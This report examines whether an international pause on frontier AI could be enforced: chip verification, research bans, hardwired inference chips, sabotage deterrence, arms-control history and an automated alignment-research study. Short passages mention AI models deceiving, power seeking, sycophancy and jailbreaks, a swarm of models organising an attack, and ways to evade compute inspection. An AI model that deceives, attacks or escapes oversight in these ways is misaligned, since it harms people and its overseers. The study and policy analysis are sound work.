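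Suppose a country has a million AI chips, and a frontier training run takes 100,000 of them for five months. The run uses 500,000 of the 12 million chip-months available in a year. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for about 96% of the chips' time.

Nobody has shown that they can do this against a determined state. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, which considers data centres that claim to be running models for customers, at least one of the following would be necessary to slow training substantially:

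- proof of what the chips were doing for more than 95% of their computation;
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy the progress of a hidden training run;
- repeating the chips' work so thoroughly that less than 0.01% of their output could carry hidden data.

Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder check that doesn't require access to anyone's code. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Answering customers' questions takes little traffic between groups, but large training runs normally require the groups to exchange huge amounts of data. Anyone trying to cheat would need a training method that uses much less communication, and researchers are working on such methods for legitimate reasons.

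Inspectors could also attach a secure processor to each chip to record its activity, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) is more cautious about hardware that would enforce limits as well as report on them. It notes that most such mechanisms are still policy proposals rather than buildable designs.

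AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments needn't wait for any of this. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the leading companies now, with read-only access to messages and work records. They would probably notice a large forbidden project, because hundreds of people would be discussing it. But they couldn't see a project outside those companies, and each country would expose its companies' secrets to its rival. Inspectors could also take new methods home, which would help their own country's companies keep up.

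Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal a project even if nobody knows where its chips are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) recommends large rewards and asylum for informants and their families. The American financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government running a secret project could guard against informants by using a small, loyal team, telling each member as little as possible and threatening their relatives.

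Anthropic itself has doubts about detection. In June 2026 it wrote that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that earlier systems of arms inspection took decades to build and earn trust, according to Rambler's *Anthropic призвала сделать паузу в разработке нейросетей и ИИ-моделей*. These difficulties are a strong reason to begin building inspection systems for AI, but a weaker reason to think they can't work. A cheat has to beat all the inspection methods at once, and the methods fail in different ways. For example, someone who forges a chip's location still has to keep the staff quiet.

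### When a run needs fewer chips

These methods work best against large training runs, but the number of chips a cheat needs falls as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 3,700 in three years. If it rises sixfold every year, the same run will need about 460.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips after three years | After five years | After ten years |
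|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 times | 72,000 | 58,000 | 33,000 |
| 1.8 times | 17,000 | 5,300 | 280 |
| 3 times | 3,700 | 410 | 2 |
| 6 times | 460 | 13 | Fewer than one |

At about $31,000 a chip, the cost of the chips would fall from $3.1 billion to $115 million in three years if the number needed dropped to a third each year, or to $14 million if it dropped to a sixth. In the example of a country with a million chips, inspectors would have to account for 99.85% of chip time to rule out a training run on 3,700 chips, the number needed after three years at the slower rate.

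Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. MIRI uses threefold. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Amodei guessed about fourfold in his 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Sixfold is therefore a pessimistic case, though the historical figures may understate gains now that AI helps with the research.

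A cheat with few chips may benefit less than these averages suggest. Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most important improvements depends on the scale of training. A cheat that reaches today's frontier also may not pass it, and a coalition that already has such models loses little if a cheat gets one too, unless the models are dangerous.

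One argument for pausing early is that a pause would be harder to enforce later. *AI breakout time* points out that, as AI speeds up research, a cheat who starts from more capable models needs less time to reach a dangerous one. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that once dangerous models exist, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters that can run them, which might be prohibitively difficult.

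A developer can also get more from a model without training it further, by letting it reason for longer, try many answers or work as a team of agents. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that a model trained below a legal limit could reach frontier performance this way. A treaty that counted only training compute would miss this.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* raises the objection that no restraint will hold if nobody can verify frontier capability. A treaty can limit chips and training instead of verifying capability directly, but better algorithms weaken the link between chips and capability every year. *Is a pause enforceable*, which introduces the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every enforcement policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which it stops working. A pause could then last only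 until dangerous runs become that small.

### Restricting research

Limits on research are meant to postpone that moment by slowing the discovery of better algorithms, but they are much harder to enforce than limits on chips. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no way to find them all.

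However, many ideas that look good in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers who want to advance the frontier need to test their ideas on more chips, which inspectors are more likely to notice. How much research depends on large experiments is still disputed.

Scher lists 28 ways to check that people are obeying a research ban or to make cheating less likely. They fall roughly into four groups.

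| Aim | Examples | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find secret projects | Informants, spying, search warrants, sting operations | A state protects its own project |
| Watch known AI developers | Resident auditors, AI review of code, plans registered in advance | Staff do the work elsewhere, or trick the AI reviewer |
| Check declared chips | Review of training methods, data and outputs | Researchers use undeclared chips |
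| Stop forbidden knowledge spreading | Controls on algorithms and on AI that can do research | Someone leaks a method or a model |

Some of these methods have precedents. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at the country's nuclear power plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff and search any site at short notice, although no country has demanded such a search. Lie detectors are less promising because scientists have not established that they work for screening. Scher would use them only to prompt further investigation.

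Automating AI research makes enforcement harder in one way and easier in another. A government might manage to interview the people able to advance frontier AI, even if there are tens of thousands of them, but it can't find every copy of an AI system that does the same work. On computers it knows about, though, it could monitor these systems far more closely than most people would accept for human researchers.

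Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort spent on frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, mainly because most people and investors obey the law. If progress slowed to a tenth of its usual rate, the yearly gain would fall from 3 times to about 1.12 times, the rate in the first row of the earlier table. After ten years, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would still need about 33,000.

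Progress might not fall that far. If the first researchers to leave are the least productive, a tenth of the effort could yield much more than a tenth of the progress. If progress continued at half the usual rate, the run would need only about 410 chips after ten years. A secret state programme could also keep its best people, though it would no longer learn much from the rest of the world's publications. A research ban doesn't need to catch everyone, but the length of a pause depends heavily on how well the ban works.

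### How the time to respond shrinks

Growth in chips can weaken a pause even if everyone keeps to it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes about 11% of the capability gap each month. At the start, learning from the leader accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

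In Gan's model, if the leader stops, the follower slows down as it catches up, because it has less left to learn. It takes 12 months to catch up, twice the measured lead. This fits the suggestion in *America First* that the United States could pause alone for longer than its lead. But the 12-month figure isn't independent evidence, because Gan took it from the AI Futures Project's judgement and fitted the strength of learning to match.

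Gan's other result on slowing down alone is worse for Amodei's proposal. One rule in Gan's model delays the use of new AI models in research, as Amodei's waiting period would, and another caps the monthly risk of catastrophe. If the follower keeps racing, both rules make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one. The rules slow the leader most when AI is already very capable, so the follower can catch up at the most dangerous stage. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. The extra risk would probably be smaller with a more careful follower.

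Even if both countries agree to pause, either might restart in secret. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Two years into the pause, the follower can therefore do its own research at four times the original rate. If it restarts at that point, it can reach the level where the leader stopped in 5.74 months instead of 12, even though both countries kept the agreement until then.

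With less warning, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, if they have less than 6.89 months left to respond, that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

| Case | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't hold even at the start |
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
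| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |

Throughout a five-year pause like the one in Plan A, each country would need to have enough time to respond to cheating, and monitoring could not burden either country more than the agreement benefited it. None of the cases above meets both conditions.

The exact months depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they are a poor basis for a treaty. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring. Inspections might also expose secrets, so the real limit could be shorter. Closely matched countries would have even less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

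Companies would also have more chips when they restarted after a pause. This compute overhang was a concern in the 2023 debates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that an early 12-month pause still lowers total risk in its main scenario. The pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while it lasts and subtracts 0.201 afterwards. If the pause starts after month 12.8, it raises total risk.

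A treaty could avoid much of this by stopping the growth in chips that can train frontier models. It would also have to slow algorithmic research, because threefold yearly gains in efficiency would increase what the existing chips can do almost as fast as adding chips at Gan's fourfold yearly rate would.

### A hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and Holliday, proposed a pause that would stop this growth. For about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run approved models but can't practically train new ones. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) also wants a pause to target chips.

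Inference means using a finished model, for example to answer a question, without changing its weights. Training has to calculate how each weight contributed to an error, change billions of weights, and share the changes among thousands of chips. Holliday explains that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training requires. In the strictest version, the manufacturer would build one approved model's weights into the circuits.

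Chips of that kind already exist. The company Taalas has built a small Llama model into a chip and claims that the chip produces up to 17,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second, according to sources listed in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026). AMD, one of Nvidia's rivals, bought Taalas in August. Such chips are a risky investment now because new models quickly replace old ones, but a pause would make them more attractive.

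Governments would still have to register existing chips, check that nobody was using them for training, and retire them as inference-only chips became available. Scientists might keep some for open research at internationally supervised sites.

Fithian thinks imperfect checks could be enough at first because a violation would be so large. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Someone who wanted to go well beyond it would need even more chips and would have to pretend they were being used for something else. This argument is persuasive for the first few years. But if efficiency tripled every year, a run like Astra's would need only about 400 chips halfway through a ten-year pause and two by the end. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that how long the pause can last depends on these gains. A hardwired pause of ten years therefore needs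 an effective research ban as well.

The proposal has other weaknesses, some of which its supporters concede in Mint. If the first count of chips missed too many, countries might not sustain the pause. The companies that own the approved models could become monopolists unless governments regulated them. A dangerous flaw discovered later in a permanently built-in model would be hard to correct.

The ten-year plan also assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can check that the other has paused. It therefore offers a way to make an agreement last, but gives neither country a new reason to sign one.

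### Coercing a country that refuses

If a country refuses to join, the coalition can withhold chips, rented compute, and parts for chipmaking machines. PauseAI says ASML can disable its lithography machines remotely, a feature intended mainly for use if Taiwan is invaded. These sanctions could stop a small country that depends on imports. Fithian thinks that they could greatly slow the United States or China, but that forcing either to pause would be much harder than persuading it to agree.

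In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a harsher form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres. A state that expects this has less to gain from racing. Unlike a treaty, the threat doesn't need the target's agreement, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers can already make it.

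But an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. A rival would also struggle to know when to attack, because AI improves gradually and partly in secret, unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable. A government might destroy a harmless project or wait until it was too late. Since the first attacks would be covert, the target might blame the wrong country.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can reduce the danger by agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance and building large data centres far from cities. A government could also try covert sabotage before it used bombs. They also think a country facing permanent domination would consider an attack with or without a declared policy, so it is better for everyone to know the rules.

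This is a reasonable answer to the risk of accidental war, but the mildest attacks may also be the weakest deterrent. A developer can restore a corrupted training run from a backup. Bombing is a more serious threat, but it works only while the project needs a large data centre that its enemies can find. Once a dangerous run needs only a few hundred chips, there may be no obvious target.

Deterrence therefore doesn't remove the need for verification. A government that can inspect a suspicious data centre is less likely to attack a harmless one, and has better evidence to show its allies if it finds a forbidden project.

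## What earlier attempts to restrain a technology show

Nobody has tried to enforce a halt to frontier AI, but governments and scientists have tried to restrain other technologies, often despite warnings that rivals would go ahead anyway and that those who held back would suffer for it. In the cases below, outsiders or cheats usually did carry on, but those who held back suffered for it much less often.

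### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be up to 1,000 times as powerful. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed the programme. They weren't certain that the bomb could work, but they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years.

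Six of the eight members present, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to give up the weapon unconditionally. At his security hearing, Oppenheimer confirmed that they had opposed the programme itself and not just a crash effort, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. In response to the argument that the Soviets might build the bomb anyway, the six said that an American programme would not deter them and that America's atomic bombs were enough to retaliate with.

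The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon and invite other countries to pledge the same. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country would have to test a design to be sure it worked, and other countries would very probably detect preparations that had reached that stage.

The five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal (1949) sent President Truman their views on 9 November in *Development of a "Super" Bomb*. The two in favour, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, suggested first approaching Moscow in secret about international controls, then building the bomb if that failed. Dean feared that a public renunciation would give the Soviets a monopoly. Two weeks later, Strauss (1949) asked for work to start at the highest priority in his *Letter to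 President Harry S Truman*. He thought the Soviets might be close to finishing a bomb and would not believe an American promise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable".

On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). The United States never made the offer that Fermi and Rabi had proposed, so we don't know how Stalin would have answered it.

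Russian archives show that Strauss was right about Soviet intentions. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* dates the official Soviet effort to June 1948, after the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over American designs. But the Soviets were not close to finishing. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the work, received recommendations in June 1949 for organising it but made no new administrative decisions until the day of Truman's announcement. Within four days a Soviet committee was discussing how to make progress, and by 26 February the government had ordered a one-megaton bomb for 1954 (Goncharov, *The Race Accelerates*).

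American successes also gave the Soviets information. After a huge American test in March 1954, Soviet physicists realised that an effective design must exist, ruled out the ones they had been working on, and found the right principle within weeks. Holloway concludes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Truman's decision and the later American tests made the Soviet effort more urgent. The Americans had no information about the Soviet hydrogen programme until its first test in August 1953. In a memo published by the Office of the Historian, American defence officials wrote that they could "only assume" the Soviets might be as far along as the Americans.

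The argument that others will continue was therefore right about what the Soviets wanted, but it left out how much their speed depended on the Americans. York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, considered what the United States would have lost if it had shown restraint, as the committee advised, and the Soviets had gone ahead.

| | First Soviet hydrogen bomb of the new design | First American one |
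|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1955 | November 1952 |
| York's worst plausible case | November 1955 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| York's most probable case | 1957 or 1958 | September 1955 to April 1956 |

In both imagined cases, the Americans detect the smaller Soviet test of August 1953 and start a crash programme. At worst, they finish about five months behind the Soviets. York thought this lag would not have mattered, because either side would have needed several years to deploy the new bombs in large numbers, and the Americans had a large stock of atomic bombs in the meantime.

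York wrote before the archives opened, and they don't support all of his claims. He suggested that the Soviets might have learned from the fallout of the 1952 American test, but Holloway reports evidence that they learned nothing of interest from it. The Soviets had also begun looking for a two-stage design before that test, which makes the long Soviet delay York described less certain. But his worst case doesn't depend on any delay, so his conclusion that the United States could safely have waited still looks reasonable.

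Waiting might not have prevented the hydrogen bomb. *In any light*, by Galison and Bernstein, quotes a 1945 letter in which the physicist Edward Teller told Fermi that if the bomb was possible, "All that we can do is to retard its completion by some years". York thought a few years' delay might have been valuable, because Eisenhower and Khrushchev were more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been. He thought the chance that they would have stopped the bomb was much less than even, but worth a small risk.

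### Nuclear tests in the air

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. France, which had not joined them, tested its first bomb in 1960, and the moratorium continued. It ended after the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing. Within about two months the Soviet Union had exploded dozens of bombs, including the largest ever built. It had used the pause to prepare for the next round, while the Americans, who were less prepared, did not begin their main series of atmospheric tests until the following April.

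Two years later the same three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border, according to the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*. Aditya Sinha points out in The New Indian Express that the treaty "banned only what could be seen". Distant instruments could detect atmospheric tests much more easily than underground ones.

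France and China refused to sign the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. None of the treaty's three original members went back to atmospheric testing, which shows that restraint can hold while outsiders continue. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* reports that 116 countries have signed, including India, Israel and Pakistan, and that France and China now comply without signing.

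The members of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty could tolerate France and China staying out partly because both were far behind. The treaty would probably have collapsed if the Soviet Union had stayed out and kept testing. Members also gave up little, since they could keep improving their weapons through underground tests, and the two superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. A ban on releasing new AI models would similarly let companies continue their internal research.

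The 1963 test ban was hard to extend into a complete ban because all three original members must approve any amendment (Centre for International Law, *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, 1963). When other members tried to add underground tests in 1991, American opposition was enough to stop them. MIRI's draft AI treaty also gives its founding members a veto, which could make it similarly hard to extend.

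### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let five countries keep their weapons for the time being. Other members had to renounce them and admit inspectors, and in return they could get help with nuclear power. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built bombs. North Korea joined, broke the rules, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

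*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, treats this record as the main argument against a similar treaty for AI. It counts five recognised nuclear states when the treaty was ratified and four more since. The count is slightly unfair, because Israel probably had a bomb before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. More importantly, four new nuclear powers looks like success compared with Kennedy's forecast, and like failure only if the alternative was none. But Kennedy was warning about a danger and had a reason to make it sound large, and some of the countries he worried about might never have built a bomb even without the treaty.

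The article's better argument is that American protection did more than the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Most American allies stopped short of building them because they expected the United States to defend them, while Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain. This seems right but incomplete, because protection and inspection work well together. Protection gives a country less reason to want a bomb, and inspection helps its neighbours believe that it doesn't have one.

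A coalition that wanted countries to stay out of frontier AI might also have to protect them from countries that develop it. The Free Beacon doubts that Washington could offer this protection, because cyberattacks are already so common that no country would trust another to punish them.

The treaty's inspections had a serious gap at first, because inspectors mostly checked the sites that Iraq, a member, had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. From 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked members to accept wider inspections. An AI treaty that began by counting the chips in declared data centres would have the same gap, and its members might not get a chance to close it later.

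### A secret programme inside a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest example for people who expect cheating. The United States gave up its biological weapons unilaterally in 1969, and the convention banned them for all its members from 1975. The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

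The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in nominally civilian research institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

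So a large programme stayed mostly hidden for well over a decade. This should worry anyone who proposes an AI agreement based on promises, and it shows why Scher wants rewards and asylum for informants. The case is weaker evidence against an agreement with inspectors, because the convention had none.

The United States kept its side of the bargain on biological weapons and did not lose the Cold War as a result. It could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so it didn't need biological weapons of its own. As with the hydrogen bomb, a country could withstand cheating by the other side because it had something else to rely on.

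### Making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries that stayed out could plausibly have undermined the agreement, because CFCs were useful and profitable and those countries could have sold them to everyone who still wanted them.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol stopped members from buying CFCs and other controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 members could no longer sell to them either. A non-member could escape the bans only by showing that it met the protocol's limits anyway. A country that stayed out would keep the right to make CFCs but lose most of its customers and suppliers.

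China and India still refused to join at first, because they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. They joined in the early 1990s, after the members set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and the world has since phased out almost all the chemicals covered by the original agreement.

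Some producers have also cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and researchers used other measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. They didn't need permission to inspect the factories, because they could measure the gas in the air. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

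MIRI's draft treaty includes trade bans like those in the Montreal Protocol, but they would put less pressure on the United States or China, which have large markets of their own. The protocol also had help from industry, because DuPont, the biggest producer of CFCs, could hope to sell the replacements.

### Restraint among scientists

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, nobody ignored the request, although the group had no power to punish anyone and a scientist who went ahead might have made a major discovery. The usual argument against restraint implies that somebody would have done so. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, where scientists agreed to resume most of the work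 under safety rules.

The moratorium was short, covered only some experiments, and involved relatively few laboratories whose leaders knew one another. Scientists also knew roughly what they needed to do to restart. Other temporary halts have been harder to end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its oldest nuclear power stations, and this halt became a complete phase-out of nuclear power.

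A similar norm against editing the genes of human embryos to produce children failed to deter the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A few colleagues knew beforehand and didn't stop him. But the breach did not start a race. Scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment in the next few years.

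He had hoped for fame, so he had to reveal what he had done, and other scientists could deny him the approval he wanted. An AI company that broke a similar norm could profit from the result without its rivals' approval and without telling them how it achieved the result.

### Choosing the cases

Either side can easily win this argument by choosing the right examples. Opponents of a pause tend to mention the hydrogen bomb, North Korea and the Soviet biological programme, while supporters prefer the ozone layer, Asilomar and the countries that never built nuclear weapons. Both sides can also cite the same case, depending on what they count as success. The test ban, for example, reduced fallout but did not stop the development of nuclear weapons.

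Other biases in the historical record are less obvious. Governments are most likely to sign treaties about things they can do without, and successful secret cheating leaves no record, so restraint may look easier than it is. But people remember the technologies that someone built and forget the ones that everyone abandoned, which makes restraint look harder than it is.

Counting successes and failures would therefore tell us little. The nuclear and biological cases also involve many of the same governments during the same rivalry, so they are not fully independent. It is more useful to ask which features made restraint easier or harder, and whether AI has them.

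### How AI compares

| Technology | Can outsiders see it? | Who can supply it? | Commercial value | Reward for being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb in 1949 | The tests, but not the research | Two countries | None | Seemed huge, proved modest |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Yes | A few countries | Almost none | Small, since underground tests were legal |
| New nuclear powers | Partly | A limited number of countries | None for bombs, large for nuclear power | Small, since others already had bombs |
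| Biological weapons | Hardly at all | Many countries | None for the weapons | Small for a country with nuclear weapons |
| CFCs | Yes, in the air | A limited number of chemical companies | Large, but substitutes existed | Went to whoever sold the substitutes |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Only if scientists published | A few laboratories | Uncertain at the time | Scientific credit |
| Gene-edited babies | Only if someone told | Many laboratories and clinics | Small so far | Fame |
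| Frontier AI | Large data centres, but not what they are doing | Very few makers of the best chips | Very large | Unknown, possibly enormous |

AI development is harder to monitor than nuclear tests but easier to monitor than biological weapons. Sinha notes that American and Soviet negotiators could cap missiles because satellites could count them, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the building might be able to tell the difference, but the 1963 test ban treaty worked without on-site inspections. If dangerous training runs come to need fewer chips, monitoring AI will become more like monitoring biological weapons.

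The small number of chip suppliers is the feature of AI that most favours restraint. The most advanced chips all depend on ASML's machines, whereas uranium comes from many countries. For now, this gives a coalition at least as much control over the supply of new chips as governments have had over nuclear materials. The Australian Institute of International Affairs published the opposite view, that a bomb needs rare materials and visible facilities while the ingredients of AI are spread across the world economy. This is true of data, algorithms and talent, but not of the best chips.

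Commercial value makes a technology much harder to restrain. The commissioners told Truman that the hydrogen bomb had "no apparent peacetime application", so giving it up would not have deprived anyone of a medicine or a job. CFCs are the best example of a profitable technology that governments banned, but they had replacements that did the same work, whereas existing AI models can only partly replace more advanced ones. The recombinant DNA moratorium came before there was much of an industry to object. AI companies, by contrast, already have huge revenues and have promised to spend far more on compute.

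The reward for being first is the hardest feature to compare between earlier technologies and AI. In 1949 American military leaders thought a Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb would be intolerable. The United States then had the new bomb design three years before the Soviet Union did, but gained no lasting dominance from it. Governments may be overestimating the value of an AI lead in the same way.

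But a country may have much less time to catch up with a rival's breakthrough in AI than it would have had with the hydrogen bomb. In 1953 the Americans could have noticed a Soviet test and still had time to catch up, because a country needed years to turn a successful test into a large arsenal. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI model as soon as it has trained it, and those copies might help to build the next one. A country would have even less time to respond if its rival kept the model secret.

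## Whether compute spent at the frontier buys safety

Whether a careful developer's safety work outweighs the acceleration it causes depends on how the developer uses its compute. It could use the compute in at least four ways, which protect different people.

| Use of compute | Does it need the newest models? | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the newest models | Yes, but access to them is enough | The developer's own users, and others if rivals adopt the findings |
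| AI systems doing alignment research | It needs capable AI researchers, which can work on weaker models | The same people |
| Defence, such as finding software flaws | It needs models about as good as the attackers' | Anyone whose systems get repaired |
| Longer testing before release | It needs the model in question | People whom that model could harm |

Only defence protects people from an outsider that ignores what the careful developer learns. Better alignment methods make an outsider's model safer only if the outsider uses them, and testing one developer's model for longer has no effect on anyone else's. Someone who is sure that outsiders will continue should therefore give priority to defence and to making alignment methods easy enough for a hurried rival to adopt.

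### Whether researchers need the newest models

In its research agenda for the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic repeats its long-held view that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. Amodei says the models of 2023 were so weak that slowing down then to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The Hugging Face break-in supports him, because researchers could not have observed a swarm of 2023 models organising an attack.

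But in the same essay Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If they are, researchers could study them for years without anyone training better ones. So although the comparison with bacteria is a good reason not to have stopped in 2023, it is a poor reason to keep going now. Amodei could answer that each generation shows failures the previous one didn't. That is probably true, but it will be just as true of later generations, and eventually the model researchers want to study will be too dangerous to build.

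Researchers also don't need to work for the company with the best model. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would see the newest models and how the companies train them, and a law could give academics similar access. A developer's ability to change the training and see what difference that makes is harder to share. Doing this at the frontier is too expensive for almost anyone else, though researchers can do it cheaply with small models.

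### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems can also turn compute into alignment research by doing the research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) on ten known failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests). Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic.

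For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train a small open model of two to seven billion parameters. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their results before trying again.

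The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. A model that began at 40% on a benchmark and reached 70% had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also excluded methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

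For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They reduced bad behaviour in almost all the simulated conversations meant to provoke it.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, every human idea either scored zero or made the model worse at other tasks.

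The comparison was lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea once and couldn't improve it after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison is better evidence that agents can try many more ideas than people can. The agents didn't need people to suggest a direction, since runs that began from a human idea did no better than the others. But they relied heavily on ideas people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper.

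A smaller test came closer to what a frontier company would want. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on Epoch's capability index. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether a model could align a successor far more capable than itself.

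This kind of research is cheap. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, not counting the chip they used to train the small models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in Anthropic's earlier test, in which Claude outperformed two human researchers, nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. A university could afford either experiment, so neither shows that a developer needs to spend much of its compute on safety. The limit on this type of research is the supply of problems that can be scored reliably.

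### When nobody can check the answer

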